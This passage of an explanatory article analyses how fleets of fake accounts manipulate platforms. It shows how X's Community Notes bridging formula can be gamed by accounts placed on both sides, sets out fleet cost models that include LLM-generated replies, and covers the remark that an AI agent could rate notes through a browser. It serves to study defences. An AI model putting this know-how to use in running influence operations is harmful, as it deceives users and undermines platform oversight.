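The rater term is high for people who rate most notes helpful. The system estimates each viewpoint as a single number from past ratings, and in practice these numbers mostly follow the left-right political divide. If a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive, and the formula attributes part of the rater's approval to shared politics. The note term is the approval that remains, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

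The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on the note term is five times that on the viewpoints, so the fit attributes as much approval as it can to shared politics. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on the note term has the same effect as starting every note with about nine extra ratings that pull its term toward zero. A note with evenly balanced support needs at least 14 helpful ratings from typical raters to reach the threshold of 0.40.

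In an invented example, ten people with a viewpoint of 0.5 rate a partisan note helpful, and ten with a viewpoint of −0.5 rate it not helpful. An operator then adds 40 helpful ratings. The table uses the real penalties and typical values for the other terms, and holds the raters' own values fixed.

| Fake ratings | Note term | Note viewpoint | Passes both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.74 | No |
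| 40 from accounts at 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.87 | No |
| 20 from accounts at 0.5 and 20 at −0.5 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Yes |

When 40 supporters all come from one side, the system mostly responds by treating the note as even more partisan. If every rater had a viewpoint of 0.5 and rated the note helpful, the note's term would never exceed 0.29, even with a million raters. But if half of the fake accounts have histories that place them on the opposing side, the system treats the same 40 ratings as broad agreement.

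### X's current rules

X combines the formula with other checks, many of which would catch the crude attack in the table. By late 2026, the main rules for showing a note were:

- The note term must be at least 0.40, and the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.
- At least four raters on each side must have called the note helpful, and sometimes more.
- X recalculates the score without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes.
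- X compares the score with one based only on contributors whom it chose and asked to rate the note. A large difference blocks the note.
- X holds a note that qualifies for roughly 30 to 60 minutes before showing it. The decision can change until two weeks after someone wrote the note, and then it is final.

A second scoring model, which X added in November 2025, can also approve notes that have fewer ratings.

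Community Notes gives raters reputations too, in a simpler version of the influence limiter. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a contributor's rating score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, and newcomers can't write notes until they have a score of 5. A 2024 copy of Community Notes' *Contributor scores* says that only ratings made before the outcome was known count toward this record, so people can't build a reputation by copying the result. In Meta's similar programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, a newcomer's ratings count only after the first ten, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page.

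### A fleet on both sides

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one operator could fake agreement between users with opposing viewpoints. The team, from Stanford and X, ran the experiments on a copy of X's public data, not the live site. An account's viewpoint depends entirely on its past ratings, so an operator can choose that viewpoint. In the simulation, 100 fake accounts acquired viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4, which covers both sides.

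The researchers then calculated how many notes under two weeks old an operator could lift over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings. The main figure is 10.7 percent of notes that scored below the median, assuming fake accounts could have viewpoints anywhere from −1 to 1. Within the range that the simulated accounts reached, it was 7.0 percent. The operator could lift 27.2 percent of all notes below the threshold, but none that scored low enough to count as unhelpful.

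The researchers estimate that ten accounts with prepaid phone numbers could do this for about $30 a month. The estimate covers only the core formula and assumes that no genuine contributors react. Once X starts showing a note, it attracts new ratings, which can remove a bad note. Reusing the ten accounts would spread the cost over many notes but make the group easier to detect.

X's main response to this work was to introduce a comparison with contributors it chooses itself, so an operator can no longer decide which accounts take part. If X picks 100 contributors at random from a million, an operator who controls 1,000 of the million will have 0.1 accounts picked on average. To average ten, the operator would need 100,000 accounts.

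The protection weakens if fakes answer more often than people do. If 5 percent of genuine contributors respond to a request and every fake does, the 1,000 fakes make up 0.1 percent of the accounts X asks but about 2 percent of those that answer. The requested ratings also seem scarce. In one of Laprevotte's comparisons, only 5.5 percent of 11,498 unpublished notes had the three requested ratings needed for a grade, though X may collect more for notes that are about to appear.

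### Blocking a note is easier

A fleet of fake accounts can also rate good notes as unhelpful. Laprevotte simulated both kinds of attack by adding ratings from established accounts to 10,000 notes of each type.

| Accounts, at most | Unpublished notes pushed over the threshold | Published notes pushed below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

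In the simulation, one account removed almost a quarter of the published notes, probably because many had barely qualified. Half of the notes that X published had a term below 0.416 in Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core formula. The simulation leaves out X's other safeguards, and the reconstruction reproduces X's decisions only moderately well, so these figures are better evidence of the formula's weakness than of the risk on the live site.

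Laprevotte proposes a further rule that would publish a note if the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for at least five notes that X has already published. The rule compares support and opposition on each side separately, and the note would still have to pass if it received one more strongly negative rating. Used alongside the core formula, the rule cut the share of notes that one account could remove from 24.4 to 5.6 percent, but raised the share that five accounts could get published from 4.0 to 17.7 percent. Lowering the evidence required to keep a note also lowers the evidence required to publish one, so the platform has to decide whether wrongly removing a note is worse than wrongly publishing one.

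Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that attackers needed far more accounts. They ran X's code on simulated ratings from 10,750 people, some of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 20 percent of raters worked against notes from one side, the system published none of that side's helpful notes, and its decisions about the other side's notes hardly changed. In a population that was already divided, as few as 5 percent of raters could block 90 percent of the notes they targeted.

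The two sets of results differ so much because Truong and colleagues spread the hostile raters at random over the notes, while Laprevotte sent all of them to the target. X's random requests for ratings move an operator away from Laprevotte's concentrated attack and toward Truong's random spread. Five percent of the 1.4 million accounts that have enrolled in Community Notes would be 70,000.

Filtering raters by reputation did little against a large hostile group. X removes raters who too often disagree with the final decisions, and in the simulation this filter worked until about 12 percent of raters were consistently hostile. Beyond that, the hostile raters changed the final decisions, so the filter no longer identified them. The influence limiter has the same weakness when fake accounts supply the later reactions.

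### AI writers and human raters

X allows AI to write Community Notes but not to rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this division, and X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear, so submitting more AI-written notes does not directly influence what people see.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how X controls the supply. An AI writer first has to pass automatic checks on 50 notes, covering working links, abuse and whether the note sticks to the facts. After that its daily limit depends on its results:

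hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) ÷ all notes with enough ratings to judge

A writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can submit 500. This is similar to the influence limiter, since writers can submit more notes when they are better at predicting what other people will find helpful. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

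X's own AI writer is the largest. In June 2026 it produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown, while using 22 percent of the ratings. Miller and colleagues work for X, but the independent R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, also found that AI notes did well. X showed 18.0 percent of them, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes.

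*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which X showed a larger share of the human-written notes than of the AI-written ones, though raters judged a smaller share of the AI notes unhelpful (1.12 percent against 4.13 percent). The AI writer tended to submit later, when fewer people were still rating, and X's formula holds back notes with few ratings. Part of both differences therefore comes from timing and choice of posts rather than quality.

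AI-written Community Notes have made raters scarce relative to notes. More than half of the notes without a decision have fewer than ten ratings, which is about the minimum for publication. A small group of fake accounts has more influence over a note that few real people have rated. X allows only humans to rate notes. It requires a phone number from a trusted carrier and offers no official way for programs to submit ratings, but an AI agent could still submit them by operating an ordinary account through a browser.

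Note writing is also concentrated, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026). The bots' operators can't approve their own notes, but they influence which subjects and languages get notes. Miller and colleagues found that no human had proposed a note for 42 percent of the posts with a published one.

### Bridging in a feed

Community Notes determines which corrections appear on posts. It doesn't rank posts, but a correction affects a post's reach. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. Fake accounts can therefore protect a post's reach by blocking a note, or reduce the reach of a rival's post by getting a misleading note published.

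Ranking a feed the way X selects Community Notes would be harder. X publishes about 9 percent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, but a feed has to rank posts within minutes. It would also have to use likes, which people give for many reasons besides approval. Accounts could build a convincing political history more easily through likes than through ratings of notes.

The system also measures disagreement on a single scale. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) that this can misrepresent countries divided by ethnicity, language or religion as well as politics. A note that two majority groups like could then pass as consensus while misleading people about a minority. The Board also advised Meta to initially leave out countries with a history of large coordinated disinformation networks.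 The system relies on independent raters acting in good faith, and the Board expects AI to make fake networks easier to build.

X's random requests for ratings might work better in feeds than the formula. A platform could show a new post to 1,000 randomly chosen users and count only their reactions. If an operator ran 10,000 of the platform's 100 million accounts, the sample would contain 0.1 fakes on average, and the operator could raise that number only by adding accounts. Unlike the trust-based rules, this method would give unknown authors the same test as famous ones.

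Most posts don't interest a random sample of users, though. A post about pruning roses would need a test audience of gardeners, and the platform would have to choose them by their past behaviour, which fake accounts can imitate. If 50,000 real users are keen gardeners and the 10,000 fake accounts all pose as gardeners, about one in six accounts in the test audience would be fake.

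## Making accounts and fake engagement expensive

Fake gardeners could fill a sixth of that test audience because 10,000 accounts are affordable. The phone check for a new account on X cost about 10 cents on average in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, so the operator would pay about $1,000. A platform that can't tell which gardeners are fake can still try to raise that price. A fleet pays for itself if:

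value of its reach > accounts × (creation + upkeep + expected loss to suspension) + text

An operator of fake accounts has four costs. The creation cost is the price of a working account, and upkeep covers the devices, internet connections and subscriptions that keep it running. The expected loss is what the operator spends replacing suspended accounts, and the text cost is the bill for the language model.

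### What accounts and likes cost

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for their customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, introduced an index of the vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. A verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID. It cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia.

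*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes NATO StratCom COE's latest test of the market. Between September and November 2025, the researchers bought followers, likes, comments, shares and views for posts they had made themselves, and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them. They then checked how much the platforms removed. The second column below is the Cambridge average, and the rest comes from the NATO test.

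| Platform | Phone verification | Ready-made fake account | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $0.10 | €0.013 | 82% | 43% |
| Instagram | $0.10 | €0.008 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | $0.11 | €0.072 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | $0.08 | €0.086 | 39% | 79% |
| YouTube | – | €0.067 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | – | €0.116 | 55% | 100% |
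| VKontakte | – | €0.715 | 96% | 70% |

The NATO report gives two figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. Cambridge lists the $0.08 price under Meta, which presumably means Facebook. Some ready-made accounts cost less than a phone verification, perhaps because sellers register them in bulk or without a phone check.

On average, the platforms removed 50.4 percent of the accounts, up from 13 percent in 2024, but they often left the removed accounts' reactions in place. VKontakte, a Russian network, deleted almost all the accounts but kept 70 percent of their engagement. Google, by contrast, permanently cancels the benefit of spammy links. User reports helped little. No platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the researchers reported, and X removed 2.5 percent.

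The purchase yielded about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues put the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a cent each, though they give the same total for a separate advertising test. Sellers delivered 76.5 percent of the order within 72 hours, down from 96 percent a year earlier. Slower delivery makes bought engagement much less useful for reaching a trending list, though it matters little for a follower count.

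### One fleet, four prices

Suppose an operator wants to keep 1,000 accounts replying to popular posts on X for five weeks.

The Cambridge researchers tested vendors by trying to verify US Facebook accounts. One large provider's phone numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent, largely because platforms now block the virtual numbers some vendors use. If success rates on X are similar, and the operator also pays for failed attempts, a working account costs between $0.11 and $0.48.

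X removed 82 percent of the accounts in the NATO test within five weeks. If accounts disappear at a steady rate, the operator needs this many replacements for each account it wants to keep running:

replacements = ln(1 ÷ share that survive)

For X, that is ln(1 ÷ 0.18), or about 1.7, so the fleet needs about 1,715 replacements, compared with about 41 at TikTok's removal rate.

Generating text for a fake account that writes ten replies a day would cost about 38 cents a month. This estimate assumes that the model reads 3,000 tokens of instructions, memory and conversation before each reply, then writes 150. Google charges $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, so each reply costs about 0.13 cents.

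No source here gives a price for upkeep, so the table uses an assumed $1 per account for the five weeks. The last column uses an assumed 40 views per reply, as in the earlier estimate for the Clemson reply network, for a total of 14 million views.

| Price of a working account | First 1,000 accounts | Replacements | Upkeep | Text | Total | Cost per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.11 (reliable vendor) | $111 | $191 | $1,000 | $446 | $1,748 | $0.12 |
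| $0.48 (unreliable vendor) | $476 | $817 | $1,000 | $446 | $2,739 | $0.20 |
| $5.48 (Japanese numbers, reliable vendor) | $5,478 | $9,393 | $1,000 | $446 | $16,317 | $1.17 |
| $8.11 (reliable vendor plus an $8 sign-up fee) | $8,111 | $13,909 | $1,000 | $446 | $23,466 | $1.68 |

At current list prices, a fleet of fake accounts costs far more than the text it posts only if upkeep is expensive or the platform makes new accounts hard to get. Researchers often assume that the accounts cost far more. With a reliable vendor, however, the text costs more than all the accounts, including replacements. Text costs can be lower, because Google halves its price for work that can wait, and accounts that only like posts need no text.

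It can also cost more. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised the price of its V4-Flash model in August from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens written, or half that outside peak hours. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 for the same amount. At that price, the written tokens alone would cost about $2.60 per account over the five weeks, though a short reply hardly needs such a strong model.

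Operators lose very little when a platform suspends cheap accounts. In the unreliable vendor's row, X's strict enforcement adds about $800 to the operator's costs compared with TikTok's, but with the $8 fee it adds about $13,600. In April 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company was suspending as many as 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). At that rate X would suspend about 300,000 a day, which all the operators on the site together could replace for $30,000 a day at 10 cents each.

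An operator could also buy ordinary ads instead of running a fleet. In the NATO test mentioned earlier, €130 of ads run through bought accounts produced 206,234 views, or about €0.63 per thousand. The platforms distributed these ads, so many of the viewers may have been real people. At that price, only the first two fleets are cheaper than advertising. But advertising is a rough benchmark, because an operator may want readers to think that many unconnected people hold a view, and an ad can't give that impression.

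The comparison also shows that ranking matters as much as account prices. If X hid or discounted six of every seven replies, the fleet's cost per thousand views would rise from $0.20 to $1.40, even if account prices stayed the same. However, the 82 percent removal rate was measured on bots that delivered bulk orders, and personas that act more slowly would probably last longer.

### Phone numbers and country labels

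Strict phone rules in one country don't protect its users much if operators can register accounts elsewhere. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, and few readers will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign on those apps needs local numbers. The Cambridge researchers compared verification prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by 15 percent for WhatsApp and 12 percent for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts were also more expensive, averaging $1.02 and $0.89.

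Governments can raise the price of fake accounts by regulating SIM cards. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that vendors run. Russia banned registering accounts for other people. By September 2025 vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications, but they kept selling verifications for other countries. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost many times.

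In November 2025, X made accounts' origins more visible with its "About this Account" feature. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that some pro-Trump accounts with thousands of followers turned out to be based abroad. The label makes foreign operators pay to appear local, but many of the vendors in the Cambridge study sell that service. The label also informs readers without changing the ranking, unless X uses the same data to rank posts.

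### Fees and old accounts

A fee works better than a phone check because the operator pays it again for every replacement account. X already sells its verification badge by subscription. But a payment shows only that someone had a working card, and a fee is harder to afford for a student in a poor country than for a government's propaganda office.

New barriers also don't affect existing accounts. In January 2026 Bier said X believed the Chinese government controlled 5 to 10 million accounts created before the company tightened its sign-up rules. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* (2026) reports that Bier alleged these accounts flooded Chinese-language searches with pornographic advertising during political unrest, so that users couldn't find news of the protests. Fake accounts can therefore be useful for hiding content, even when they aren't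 used to promote it. Bier made the claim in replies to users, and X published no evidence for the number or for who controlled the accounts.

If the number is right, X could remove the pool in about 17 to 33 days at the rate it reported in April, provided it could identify the accounts. Replacing the pool at today's average price would cost $0.5 million to $1 million, which a government could easily pay. Stricter sign-up rules would raise that cost, but they would also make old accounts more valuable, as they did for the dealers who supplied aged accounts to the Turkish trend operators. A platform could ask old accounts to pass the new checks before it gives their reactions full weight, but many genuine users who rarely log in would fail.

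### Proof of personhood

Phone numbers and fees are only rough substitutes for counting people. *Proof of personhood* is evidence that one distinct human stands behind an account, without necessarily naming them. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one credential. The holder could use cryptography to prove to a website that the credential is valid, without revealing their name or letting sites link their accounts. If a site allowed one account per credential, a fleet could be no larger than the number of credentials its operator obtained, with at most one per person from each issuer the site accepted.

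The best-known working system is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which issues a credential after scanning a person's irises. Reddit uses a lighter check, asking only accounts that behave suspiciously to show that a person is present, for instance with a passkey, which unlocks an account using the owner's phone or computer. This makes automation harder, but it doesn't show how many people are behind the accounts, because one worker with a phone could approve many of them.

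Privacy is the most common objection. Kenya suspended World's scanning in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in 2024. Cryptography can keep a website from learning who someone is, but the issuer still has to check that each applicant is new, which usually means storing data derived from a document or a body. Having several independent issuers would reduce the danger that one of them leaks or abuses its records, but it would also let each person hold several credentials.

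Others object that a credential shuts out people who lack documents, live far from an issuer or have good reason to fear their government. A platform can partly address this by letting everyone post and using credentials only to weight reactions. Likes from people without credentials would then count for less, as newcomers' likes do under the trust rules described earlier, which might hurt a dissident's supporters the most.

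The most relevant objection for fleets is that people can rent out their credentials or have them stolen, which no credential prevents. But rented credentials are harder to replace than SIM cards if a platform bars the credential along with the account. In the example above, keeping 1,000 accounts running for five weeks would take about 2,715 people, any of whom could report the scheme. The rent might still be low where wages are low, and a person could rent out the same credential on ten platforms at once.

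### Fake songs with fake listeners

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a scheme in which both the content and the audience were fake. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how his programs played his own songs on services such as Spotify and Amazon Music to collect royalties.

In October 2017, before he began using AI songs, Smith worked out his income in an email. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 listener accounts, and each of the 1,040 listener accounts could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, that made $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Each listener account would earn about $95 a month, far more than a subscription cost. Smith typically bought family plans to lower the cost, and paid for them with debit cards in the names of invented employees. At times he had as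 many as 10,000 accounts.

The scheme was therefore limited by its number of songs rather than its number of accounts, because too many plays of one song attracted attention. In December 2018 Smith wrote, "We need to get a TON of songs fast", to get around the services' anti-fraud policies. By then the head of an AI music company had begun to supply songs by the thousand. Smith gave them random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calorie Event". In February 2024 Smith claimed more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019. If there were 200,000 songs, each averaged about 11 plays a day, spread over several services.

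AI removed the repetition that would have exposed Smith's scheme, as varied text does for a fleet of fake accounts on a social network. The songs didn't have to be good, and no recommender had to show them to anyone. Distributors and at least one streaming service accused Smith of fraud in 2018 and 2019, but the scheme continued for years.

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). The indictment had alleged more than $10 million. In October the court sentenced him to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

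The scheme was profitable because of how streaming services divide royalties. CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi-million dollar streaming fraud* explains that on many services, a fraudster can collect more in royalties than the subscriptions cost. These services put royalties in a shared pool and divide it by total plays, so an account that plays music all day directs far more money than its own fee. Smith's income came out of other musicians' shares. If a service instead divided each subscriber's fee among the artists that person played, a fake listener could never return more than its fee, and the scheme would lose money at any size. A ranking system can apply the same idea by giving each account a fixed amount of influence to divide among everything it likes.

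### Paying less for mass-produced content

Platforms that pay creators have tightened their rules since 2025. That July, YouTube clarified that channels can't earn money from mass-produced or repetitive videos, and renamed the rule "inauthentic content". Facebook announced the same month that accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's material would get less distribution and temporarily lose access to payments. X overhauled its payments in 2026, cracking down on engagement bait and on creators who copy others, according to Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026). None of these rules bans AI-made material as such. They go some way towards the swarm researchers' proposal that platforms stop sharing revenue for fake engagement, but they mostly apply to the content rather than to who reacted to it.

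Payment rules reduce the value side of the formula, but only for operators who want a share of the platform's money. The Facebook pages full of AI images could still send their visitors to outside websites, the search spammers who overran Digg wanted links, and a government paying for influence expects no income. Since 2024, Spotify has required a track to reach 1,000 plays in a year before it earns recording royalties. This rule is better aimed at schemes like Smith's, because an operator who spreads plays thinly to avoid notice earns nothing, and one who concentrates them is easier to catch. But at 11 plays a day across four services, each of Smith's songs would have had about 1,000 plays a year on each service, so the threshold would need to be higher to stop a similar scheme.

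The platforms' interest in high activity figures may also weaken enforcement. Elon Musk said in May 2024 that X had 600 million monthly users, and he and Bier repeated the figure, but Social Media Today (2026) notes that the reported number for March 2026 was 550 million. Indicator's *2025 the year tech embraced fakeness* (2025) describes a newer conflict of interest. Meta, TikTok and Google write the rules for AI content on their platforms while trying to get as many people as possible to use their own AI tools. Advertisers have the opposite incentive because they want to pay for human attention, but they can only act on fakery they can measure.

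X has at least one engagement metric that excludes many fakes. When it claimed record engagement in January 2026, it counted only "attested" iOS devices, according to an earlier article in Social Media Today (2026). Attestation means that Apple's system has confirmed the app is running on a genuine device. X could give likes from these devices more weight in its ranking and limit how many accounts each device can use. An operator would then need a real phone for every few accounts instead of a 10-cent code. Web users would need another way to earn the same weight.
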